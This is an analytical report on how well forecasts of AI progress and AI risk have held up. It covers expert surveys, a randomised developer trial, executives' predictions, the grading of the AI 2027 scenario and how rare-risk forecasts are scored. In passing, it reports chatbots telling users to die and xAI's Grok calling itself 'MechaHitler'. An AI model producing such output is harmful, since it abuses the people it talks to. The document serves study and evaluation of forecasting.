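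The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) summarises the reasons people gave for their forecasts. Those with low forecasts stressed that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium problems in 25 years. They thought that solving another would need new concepts, whereas gifted teenagers can solve olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques. Those with high forecasts noted that AI was improving quickly on mathematics tests, and that proofs can be checked, which makes mathematics easier for AI to learn. They also cited a claim by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving a Millennium problem.

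The historical rate of one solution in 25 years implies about a 9 percent chance of another, by anyone, between September 2025 and the end of 2027. The experts' median forecast of 10 percent was therefore almost the same as a forecast that ignored AI. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, said 7 percent. He had thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and coming up with new ideas.

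Some of the pessimism came from the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award. Several forecasters thought this made 2027 nearly impossible whatever AI could do. The only prize awarded so far took more than seven years. Others disagreed about what "substantially assist" meant. The median therefore reflects beliefs about AI, prize committees and the question's wording.

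The experts also disagreed with each other. A quarter of them gave at least a 50 percent chance by 2030, while another quarter gave 10 percent or less. Murphy and colleagues found that, across all of LEAP's early questions, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. Some experts may therefore have predicted the progress in mathematics quite well, and individual scores would show whether they were also right about other things.

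### The developer trial

The clearest case of experts expecting too much from AI comes from a randomised trial. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, a random draw decided whether they could use AI. Before starting, the programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent. Outside experts in economics predicted 39 percent, and those in machine learning predicted 38 percent. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had cut their time by about 20 percent.

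This is strong evidence of an error, because random assignment rules out many other explanations. But the evidence is narrow, since the programmers used early-2025 tools on code they already understood better than any model did. METR tried to repeat the experiment and reported in February 2026 that its new estimates leaned towards a speed-up. It considered them unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, so they stayed out of the trial or withheld tasks. If AI would have helped most on the missing tasks, the new trial would understate the benefit.

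Later evidence points to a large effect, at least in one company. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. The estimate is a judgement about a whole company rather than an experimental measurement, and METR said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times wouldn't surprise it. The experts of early 2025 may have been wrong about AI's effect at the time but roughly right about its effect in the period that followed.

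### Who was right, and about what

Since 2022, forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI performs on tests, especially in mathematics, and how much money it makes. They have overestimated how much the public worries about AI and how much it helped skilled programmers in early 2025. Most correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment so far.

Forecasters may have underestimated whatever was growing exponentially because they expected the growth to slow. This would explain their errors on both benchmarks and revenue. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the people who forecast AI capabilities well did so largely by taking such growth curves seriously, and that the method can't be applied to politics or gives wrong answers there. Another explanation is that people underestimate the technology and overestimate how quickly the rest of the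 world responds. Dwarkesh Patel has said something similar, and Epoch AI thinks the AI Digest results largely support him. But this explanation doesn't fit the revenue results. Revenue depends on millions of customers and businesses changing what they do, yet even enthusiasts' forecasts were too low by almost half.

Experts have so far predicted AI progress more accurately than the public has. In LEAP's first three surveys, the public expected less progress than experts in 71 percent of comparisons, and expecting less progress has usually been wrong. The kind of expertise seems to matter little. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers differed significantly in only 32 of 408 comparisons, though chance alone would produce about 20. Those comparisons overlap, so the excess isn't strong evidence of a real difference.

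Superforecasters were clearly less accurate than experts about AI in 2022, but the gap has shrunk and may have closed. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's eventual impact about twice as much as experts did. Their median date for AGI, as LEAP defines it, is now 2047, compared with 2050 for experts, and they expect eight-hour time horizons two years sooner. Their success in geopolitical forecasting probably comes partly from a habit of predicting "no dramatic change". That habit made their AI forecasts much less accurate when progress sped up, but they also seem to revise their views more readily when the evidence contradicts them.

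These results don't support a ranking of the two groups, let alone of individuals. The tournament, the AI Digest survey and LEAP largely covered the same event, a burst of progress in language models between 2022 and 2026, so they are not three separate confirmations that people underestimate AI. By the formula in the previous section, even 30 capability questions with a correlation of 0.7 carry about as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

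The choice of questions adds to the problem. Researchers build benchmarks that current models fail, and organisers prefer benchmarks with plenty of room for improvement. A score that starts at 2 percent can hardly fall, so any large change has to be an increase. If AI progress had stalled, the same questions would have made everyone look too optimistic.

Open Philanthropy (2023) examined a Metaculus tournament on AI in which 69 of 111 questions had resolved by June 2023. It cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 earlier questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected AI to progress faster than it did. A reader who responded to that analysis by adjusting every AI forecast toward slower progress would have done badly over the next five years. Adjusting every forecast toward faster progress today relies on the same kind of evidence, because the errors are larger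 but still come from only one period of progress.

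## How company leaders, scenario writers and annual reports have done

Company leaders, scenario writers and the publishers of annual reports choose their own questions, and often decide for themselves whether they were right. This makes their records harder to interpret than those of panels and tournaments, where everyone answers the same questions, but their predictions are the ones most people have heard.

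### Company leaders

In the October 2026 review that found most forecasters too slow, Todd judged that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He wrote that anyone who assumed it would take six to 18 months for events the leaders expected in six would have done "pretty well".

The ten statements below allow a rough check of leaders' predictions. They come from Todd, jessicata, AI Forecast Ledger, press reports and OpenAI. Striking claims are more likely to appear in these sources, so the table can't show how often leaders in general are right.

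| Speaker | Claim | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI), 2024 | AI "probably" smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), early 2025 | AI agents join the workforce | End of 2025 | Missed, according to AI Forecast Ledger |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), March 2025 | AI writes 90 percent of the code | September 2025 | Missed on most readings; above 80 percent of merged code at Anthropic by May 2026 |
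| Eric Schmidt (formerly Google), July 2025 | World-class AI mathematicians "in the next one year" | July 2026 | Roughly on time |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated research intern | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's definition |
| Musk, 2025 | AI smarter than any human at anything, "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Open |
| Mustafa Suleyman (Microsoft), 2025 | AI that can act over "infinitely long time horizons" | End of 2026 | Open, but no finite test could confirm it |
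| Amodei, January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 | Open |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), 2025 | AI that invents its own scientific hypotheses | Three to five years | Open |
| Altman, 2025 | AGI "probably" | January 2029 | Open |

Three of the five settled statements fit Todd's rule. OpenAI announced its intern on schedule. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 14 months after Schmidt's forecast, which the AI critic Gary Marcus had called "pure fantasy". Amodei's forecast fell well behind schedule. If AI still wrote less than 90 percent of Anthropic's code in May 2026, 14 months had already passed instead of the six he allowed.

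Musk's record looks worse. In 2024 he expected AI to surpass any single human in 2025. In 2025 he said superintelligence might come that year and, if not, would come the next year "for sure". That means a probability of 100 percent, so if he is wrong he would get the worst possible score under any of the usual scoring rules. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that Musk also gave "100%" to AI exceeding all human intelligence combined by 2030.

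Todd's rule is little help with the open statements, because there are two ways to extend it. A delay of up to 12 months on a six-month forecast could mean that leaders' forecasts are up to a year too early, or that things take up to three times as long as leaders say. Hassabis's forecast of three to five years from 2025 would become 2028 to 2031 on the first reading and 2028 to 2040 on the second. The settled statements all had deadlines within about two years, so they can't show which reading is right.

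It is also hard to compare the leaders with the expert panels, because the leaders made broad claims about what AI would do in the world, while the panels mostly forecast benchmark scores. Todd's record shows how large the panels' errors could be. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 97 percent on FrontierMath in 2030, and it reached 94 percent about 13 months later. His forecast was too slow by a larger factor than Amodei's forecast about code was too fast. But nobody asked Amodei about FrontierMath, and his forecast might have been too slow as well.

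A prediction that comes true slightly late can also score worse than one that was off by decades. In 2024 the AI developer Aidan McLau gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so his Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.36. Someone who said 5 percent would have scored 0.0025, even if they expected no solution until the 2050s, as the median researcher did that December. AI solved one about nine months after McLau's deadline. Asking forecasters for a probability at each of several deadlines, such as the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030, would give him credit for being nearly right without excusing the miss.

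### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 The Information reported a "very specific prediction" by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that OpenAI would have systems that could do AI research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and more advanced research by March 2028. The intern prediction is unusual among those by company leaders because it named a month.

Accounts of OpenAI's confidence in the target differ. Altman had called it plausible, according to *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* (Cawley, 2026). OpenAI later called it a goal. The difference matters because a company that misses a target it called "plausible" has not made a false prediction.

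On 6 September 2026, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company announced that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". By an intern, OpenAI meant a system that could do clearly specified research work with a person directing it, including jobs that would occupy a skilled researcher for "a few days". Its evidence included the following:

- In mid-August, AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. Before June the agents' total had been lower than the humans'.
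- The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers.
- Agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, as judged by an AI classifier on tasks whose outcome it could establish.
- More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.
- High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

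Only the last three items are direct evidence of whether the system can do an intern's work, since hours and spending measure effort. The interventions don't refute the claim, because human interns need help too. But OpenAI didn't say what success rate would have met the goal, and the intervention rate it stated was for tasks much shorter than "a few days". Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes could also raise the success rate, if agents fail more often on work that is hard to check.

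Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, likewise attributed the result to the company's "own metrics". Some support came from Noam Brown, himself an OpenAI researcher, who had told The Information in July that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks.

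The claim is probably true under a reasonable reading of "intern". An entry written in October 2025 could have made it much easier to judge, for example by requiring agents to complete 70 of 100 multi-day tasks chosen by outside researchers. Someone could still write such an entry for the March 2028 target. Kahn says that system would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input, so the entry would need to specify how much less.

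### AI 2027 and the pace multiplier

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of one possible future in which AI fully automates coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026 two of its writers graded its predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) concluded that progress on the measurable predictions was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. In July Lifland and Kokotajlo revised this to about 75 percent, based on newer data and a preliminary analysis.

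These percentages are pace multipliers. A multiplier of 1 means events are moving as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. One way to calculate it is to divide the time it took to reach some level in the scenario by the time it took in reality. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication, but OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months. The multiplier is 2/6, or about 0.33.

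If reality hasn't reached the predicted level yet, we can compare the actual and predicted gains instead of the time they took. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5 percent. The score rose 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13, which gives a multiplier of about 0.19. Revenue exceeded the prediction, with OpenAI at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. The gap was larger by September 2026, when Todd notes that Anthropic was earning about $65 billion and the scenario had predicted $38 billion for its leading company.

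The choice of how to average such different numbers changed the result considerably. Lifland and Kokotajlo first combined the predictions within each category, such as compute (the computing power used for AI) or revenue, and then combined the categories. This gave 58 to 66 percent, depending on the method. Treating all 15 predictions equally gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent.

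According to the notes to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which was mostly on pace. If those seven ran at 95 percent of the predicted pace and the other eight at 55 percent, the mean of all 15 would be 74 percent. If compute instead counted as one of five categories, and the other four ran at 55 percent, the mean would be 63 percent.

This affects the forecast that the authors drew from the grading. In the scenario, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence starts about 21 months after publication and ends after about 33. Dividing those times by the multiplier gives new dates:

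| Method | Multiplier | Takeoff if the pace continued |
|---|---|---|
| Headline figure, by category | 65% | Late 2027 to mid-2029 |
| Mean of individual predictions | 75% | August 2027 to end of 2028 |
| Median of individual predictions | 84% | May 2027 to July 2028 |

The authors also expected growth in compute and staff to slow, which moved their adjusted estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

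The graders had a good argument for grouping by category, since they cared more about what AI could do than about how much computing power it used. They also published the alternative figures, and their preferred method made the scenario look less accurate. But a scoring plan written in April 2025 would have settled the method before anyone knew the results.

The later rise in the multiplier has a similar problem. By the autumn Todd was citing a range of 70 to 90 percent, but for that comparison the team had removed some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had fallen far behind the scenario. Removing expired predictions makes sense for estimating the current pace, but a judgment of the original scenario should still count its early misses.

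### The graph that didn't match the model

*AI 2027* came with a graph of predicted growth in METR's time horizon for coding. In early 2026, the 80 percent horizon was advancing at 0.66 times the pace on that graph. But the graph contained an error and didn't show a typical path from the authors' forecasting model. The horizon was advancing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the model that matched the scenario's speed.

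Lifland and Kokotajlo disclosed both numbers. A registry should score the graph, because that is what readers saw in April 2025, and report the other number next to it. They may well have intended the other path all along, but they identified it after much of the data had come in. If forecasters could replace a published curve with the one they said they had meant to publish, readers would struggle to tell whether they were correcting a real mistake or excusing a bad forecast.

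The team handled mistakes in its model more openly than most forecasters do. It offered bounties for criticism and paid $500 each to two outsiders, titotal and Peter Johnson. According to *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, fixing the problems they found, along with a few smaller ones, moved one version's median date for a "superhuman coder" from August 2027 to November 2029. The same fixes, which involved no new evidence about AI, lowered the probability of one by the end of 2027 from about 55 to 30 percent.

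The authors also graded the scenario's descriptions, whose grades depend more on who is judging. They rated as "fairly accurate" a passage in which AIs in 2025 "function more like employees", but AI Forecast Ledger marked Altman's similar claim about agents joining the workforce as missed. The scenario also predicted that there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots told users to die. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote had limited the prediction to unprompted incidents, and users had partly prompted this one, so the authors left the verdict unclear.

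### Were the authors updating?

Both authors moved their own dates for AGI later during 2025, and critics could see this as postponing a failed prediction. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* gives their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not:

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
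| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Several newspapers exaggerated the change in Kokotajlo's forecast by comparing the scenario's 2027 with his new median. The 2027 date was a mode, the single most likely year. A forecaster who thinks AGI could come much later than expected, but not much earlier, will have a median later than the mode. The comparison therefore makes it look as though he moved by almost four years, when his median moved by less than three.

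Most of the changes in 2025 were genuine updates. The authors dated them, kept the old numbers visible and usually gave reasons. In July, for example, Lifland moved his forecast from 2031 to 2033 after corrections to the model and METR's finding that AI had slowed programmers down. Kokotajlo said in November that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. The older numbers are less comparable because some of Kokotajlo's referred to other milestones, such as the automation of nearly all remote jobs.

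If forecasters can tell that they will probably move their date earlier again next year, they should move it now, so their revisions shouldn't keep going in a predictable direction. Lifland moved his date earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, then later twice. This suggests that he reacted too slowly at first, though one person's revisions are weak evidence. In 2026 the team's dates moved slightly earlier again. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes many other experts who also lengthened their timelines in 2025 and soon shortened them again.

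### Other scenarios

An outsider graded Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he wrote in 2021. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) found 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and marked 19 as totally correct. Its yearly figures add up to nine partly correct or ambiguous and seven wrong, although its printed totals are eight and six. Accuracy fell as the predictions reached further ahead, from seven out of nine for 2022 to seven out of 16 for 2024.

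This is impressive for a text written before ChatGPT, and the grader thought it had, if anything, underestimated AI's capabilities. But the grader spent only about an hour on it and relied mostly on intuition. The scenario attracted attention partly because it turned out well. We have no list of the scenarios written in 2021, so we can't tell how many others did as well or much worse.

Another outsider graded *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) marked three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. Predictions that are on track are still unresolved, so only one of the eight has a firm verdict. But the grader stated in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes the next round of grading easier to trust.

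### The State of AI Report

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has a complete record going back to 2018. Each edition makes up to ten predictions for the next 12 months, and the next edition grades them. The authors never edit the original wording, and they publish a short justification for every verdict. The State of AI Report (2026) gives these results:

| Year of prediction | Hits | Partials | Misses | Full hits only | Half credit for partials |
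|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2024 | 31 | 8 | 20 | 53% | 59% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |
| Total | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

Giving partials half credit raises the overall rate from 33/69 to 39.5/69 and more than doubles the rate for the 2025 predictions alone. A prediction can count as partial because the right event happened at the wrong size, the wrong company did it, or the result came close to the threshold. Half credit can only raise the score, because a prediction that barely crosses its threshold still counts as a full hit. The authors grade themselves and advise readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion".

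The weak results for 2025 could be chance rather than a sign that the authors got worse. With a true hit rate of 53 percent, they would get two or fewer predictions out of ten right about 4 percent of the time, so one such year in eight isn't very surprising.

The authors report scoring higher on products and company behaviour (75 percent, with half credit) than on geopolitics or investment (38 percent each). But the last two categories have only four predictions each, so one different verdict could move either score by 25 points. The table by topic also covers only 57 of the 59 predictions graded at the time, leaving out one hit and one miss.

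The larger limitation is that the predictions have no probabilities. If each event had a 50 percent chance, we would expect about 34 hits from luck alone, almost exactly the 33 that the authors got. If each had a 20 percent chance, we would expect 14, and 33 would be extraordinary. The authors argue that most of their predictions concerned unlikely events, which is plausible, but nobody recorded how unlikely the events seemed at the time. The website now lets readers vote on the nine open predictions for 2027. If the authors save those votes before the outcomes are known, they will have a crowd forecast to compare with their own predictions.

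Like the leaders, they sometimes expected things too early. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls.

### What the speakers stand to gain

Company leaders need investors, which may give them a motive to exaggerate. Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers see leaders' claims about AGI as marketing spin, and that such predictions help justify enormous spending. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* compared trusting AI executives about AGI to trusting tobacco executives about the safety of tobacco. Neither source measures how much this motive affects leaders' predictions, which would require comparing what leaders say in public with what they privately believe.

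Todd's finding suggests that the effect on near-term claims was modest, since the leaders were more accurate than many forecasters with nothing to sell. But leaders also see unreleased models, which should make them more accurate than outsiders, so they could have exaggerated what they knew and still made better forecasts.

The timing of an announcement is also weak evidence of whether it is true. *We now have an AI research intern* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Altman repeated at OpenAI's developer conference that the company had a research intern, he also told CNBC that he had no timeline for a stock-market listing. A company that might one day sell shares benefits from announcing such progress whether or not the claim is true.

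Leaders also say things that could deter investors. Alongside the intern announcement, OpenAI published an essay by Pachocki, who wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. This looks like evidence of sincerity, but warning that a product is dangerously powerful is also a way to advertise its power.

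The predictions people publish seem to depend on what attracts attention as well as on what they believe. The *State of AI Report* openly prefers bold predictions, because predicting that nothing unusual will happen "would score well and say nothing". *AI 2027* repeatedly stressed its uncertainty, yet some newspapers implied that it was confident about 2027.

People who want to warn the public have a reason to emphasise early dates, since they may think a false alarm does less harm than a failure to warn. The *AI 2027* team said they wanted readers to avoid being confident that AGI was far away. Even so, in 2025 they moved their medians to later dates and chose the less flattering multiplier. If the wish to warn influenced them, it probably affected their choice of scenario more than their stated probabilities.

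Concern for reputation can push dates later. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten found it suspicious that Cotra and another forecaster had revised their estimates in the same direction as the general mood. Cotra had attributed her revision mainly to further thought and conversation, not new events. The suspicion is unproven, because good arguments may have shifted the mood too.

Lifland wrote in his notes that in 2021, when his median forecast for AGI was 2060, he discounted the views of people in AI safety because he thought the field attracted those who expected AGI soon. By mid-2024 his median had moved to 2035. He couldn't remember exactly why, but thought it was partly from "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines".

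## Recording and scoring predictions of risk

Most of the forecasts scored so far were about what AI systems can do or how much money they earn. Predictions of harm are harder to score. Disasters are rare, so usually nothing happens, which does little to show whether a small chance or a tiny chance was the better forecast. Many of these predictions have deadlines decades away. Nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of human extinction. A warning can also lead people to prevent the disaster, which makes the forecaster look wrong.

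### How many rare events it takes

Suppose that each of a series of possible accidents has a 1 percent chance of happening. Ana gives each one 1 percent, which is exactly right, and Ben gives each one 5 percent. Seismologists face the same problem when they compare forecasts of large earthquakes, and Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, give formulas for the average difference between two scores and how much it varies. With the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, the calculation goes as follows:

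1. If an accident doesn't happen, Ana scores 0.01² = 0.0001 and Ben scores 0.05² = 0.0025. Lower is better, so Ana gains 0.0024 on him.
2. If it happens, Ana scores 0.99² = 0.9801 and Ben scores 0.95² = 0.9025. Ben gains 0.0776.
3. Ana's average gain per accident forecast is 0.99 × 0.0024 − 0.01 × 0.0776 = 0.0016.
4. The two possible results are 0.0024 + 0.0776 = 0.08 apart, so the standard deviation is 0.08 × √(0.01 × 0.99) = 0.00796, about five times the average gain.
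5. Over n independent forecasts, the standard error of the average is 0.00796/√n. For Ana's expected lead to equal two standard errors, n must be (2 × 0.00796/0.0016)², or about 100.
6. Even then, luck would leave her measured lead below two standard errors about half the time. To have an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant lead, replace the 2 with 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8. The answer is then about 200.

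These figures are approximate, because the formulas are less accurate when only one or two accidents happen. They also assume that the accidents are independent. If every pair of accidents has a correlation of just 0.05, 100 accidents contain about as much information as 17 independent ones.

The log score doesn't solve the problem. In this example, it takes about 175 forecasts to produce a gap of two standard errors with the log score, more than with the Brier score. But if the true chance is 5 percent, so that Ben is right and Ana's estimate is too low, it takes about 300 forecasts with the log score and about 475 with the Brier score.

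The log score also handles dismissive forecasts better than the Brier score does. In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2018) considers an event with a true chance of 1 in 1,000. A forecaster who says it is impossible gets a better Brier score, on average, than one who says 1 in 400. A forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true probability, so people who dismiss a rare risk can score better than people who moderately exaggerate it. The log score avoids this because a forecast of zero gets an infinite penalty if the event happens.

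A registry should therefore score predictions of rare risks with the log score and report them in a separate table. It should also let forecasters enter probabilities as "1 in N", down to one in a million, because the 0.1 percent minimum for other entries is too high for some of these questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2030 was one in a million.

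### Extinction and successful warnings

Extinction can happen only once, and scoring forecasts of it also gives forecasters a reason to be dishonest. Scores can be calculated only if people survive, and in that case a forecast of zero scores best. A forecaster who thinks extinction is 10 percent likely therefore gets a better score by reporting zero. A registry should record forecasts of extinction, because they influence policy, but it shouldn't score them or pay prizes for them.

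Even for smaller disasters, publishing a forecast can make it wrong by changing what people do. Suppose Ana says there is a 20 percent chance that a software flaw will shut down a hospital network next year. The hospitals read her forecast and fix the flaw, which cuts the chance to 2 percent. If she had predicted their reaction and said 2 percent, they might not have fixed the flaw, and the chance would have stayed at 20 percent, so neither number is correct once the hospitals have read it.

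Early warnings about AI may already have become less accurate because they helped draw attention to the danger. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, six participants who were worried about AI lowered their estimates of the danger. Three of them said this was because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to it after the release of GPT-4.

Some scholars would penalise forecasters more for underestimating an existential risk than for overestimating it, since underestimating it could be fatal. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, oppose this because it would reward exaggeration and damage forecasters' credibility. They would keep the scoring neutral and let policymakers decide how much caution a given probability justifies. Neutral scoring seems right for a registry, because a small probability can justify action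 without being exaggerated. For example, a 1 percent chance of a million deaths is an expected loss of 10,000 lives.

### The tournament's long-term estimates

The 2022 tournament is the best-known attempt to estimate these risks numerically. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent, and the experts' was about 3 percent. The superforecasters gave a 2.13 percent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Their estimate of extinction more than quadrupled when they assumed that very powerful AI would exist by 2070, so part of the disagreement about danger may be about when such AI will arrive.

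Waiting until 2100 would hardly help settle which group was right. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.6 percent chance of surviving until then, and the experts gave it 97 percent, so survival is only about 1.03 times as likely under the superforecasters' estimate as under the experts'.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their estimates of long-term risk, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

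So nobody can cite the short-term scores as evidence for 0.38 percent or for 3 percent. Neither the superforecasters' reputation in geopolitics nor the experts' better forecasts of AI test scores settles which estimate is right. Predicting a test score mostly requires a good sense of the trend, but predicting extinction also requires a view on whether AI systems will develop dangerous goals and how well society will respond.

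But the result doesn't show that the two estimates are equally credible, or that forecasting skill is useless over long periods. Many of the 38 questions were related, so luck probably explains much of the difference between people's scores, which would hide a real correlation. If the true correlation between skill and views on risk were 0.3, but only 30 percent of the variation in scores reflected skill, the measured correlation would be about 0.16. Among 169 people, correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction can easily arise by chance, so the tournament would have had only about an even chance of detecting the relationship.

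### OpenAI's risk levels

Some risk questions can be answered quickly. The AI Digest survey included questions about whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its models. Three of them could still be scored after OpenAI dropped the persuasion category.

| Would OpenAI raise the level by the end of 2025? | Median forecast | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
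| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, from medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy, from low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |

The average score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50 percent every time. This is very weak evidence about forecasting skill because it covers only three questions, all about one company's models in one year. Many respondents explained their answers to the biological and chemical question. According to Epoch AI, they doubted that a model could help experts develop a truly new kind of threat, and they seem to have been right. But a model could also reach the high level by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5.2 met this condition, which respondents didn't expect.

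The levels in the three results record OpenAI's judgement of what a model could do, not whether anybody was hurt. Binksmith and colleagues specified in the questions that the levels describe the model before OpenAI adds safeguards. A model could reach the high level and never contribute to an attack, because the safeguards work or nobody tries, while a lower-rated model could contribute to one if its safeguards fail. With the same model, a more cautious company might also raise the level sooner, before the evidence is clear.

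A registry should therefore label these entries as forecasts of a company's assessment. It should pair each one with an entry about actual incidents, such as the number of serious cyberattacks in which investigators find that AI played an important part. If the levels keep rising but the number of incidents doesn't, readers could ask whether the safeguards worked or the levels were too cautious.

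### AI and biological risk

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* tried to connect AI test results to actual harm. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters. They estimated the chance that in 2028 people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic that killed more than 100,000, and then estimated it again under various assumptions about what AI could do by early 2026.

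The median expert put the chance at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most participants didn't expect AI to do that until after 2030. The institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The experts also thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. In one scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to do a difficult piece of laboratory work, their median estimate was 1.25 percent. It fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required suppliers of genetic material to screen customers and orders.

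Later forecasts don't support the conclusion that the risk is now 1.5 percent. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes another survey, which the institute began planning in August 2025, after o3 had passed the test. The 77 respondents gave a median of 0.3 percent for a similar disaster in 2028, the same as the original estimate without any assumption about AI. They were different people, and their definition was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Even so, the estimate hadn't risen as the earlier answers implied it should. Perhaps the new respondents hadn't heard about o3's result, or people may react more strongly to an imagined test result than to a real one.

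The second survey accompanied a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site, in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks. One group could use the internet and the other could also use AI models. The median forecaster expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to complete the three main tasks, but the actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 percent. These forecasters overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory, although experts had earlier underestimated how well it would do on a written test. The virologists did worst, with a median forecast of 40 percent for the AI group, compared with 16 percent from the superforecasters.

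If the two groups were about the same size, these percentages represent only about five successes without AI and four with it. By a rough calculation, the results rule out the 15-point benefit that the forecasts implied, but not a benefit of about six points. The trial tested models from mid-2025, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's decision to give a later model a higher risk level. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

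### Conditional forecasts

The epidemic estimates are conditional forecasts, meaning probabilities that apply only if something else happens first. A forecaster can use them to warn about a danger without being wrong if people prevent it. Ana could put the risk at 20 percent if the hospitals don't fix the flaw and 2 percent if they do.

The registry can score only the forecast whose condition comes true. If the hospitals fix the flaw, nobody will ever know whether the 20 percent forecast that persuaded them was right. Conditional forecasts also require more data. If a condition is met one time in ten, the number of accidents needed in the earlier calculation rises from 100 to 1,000.

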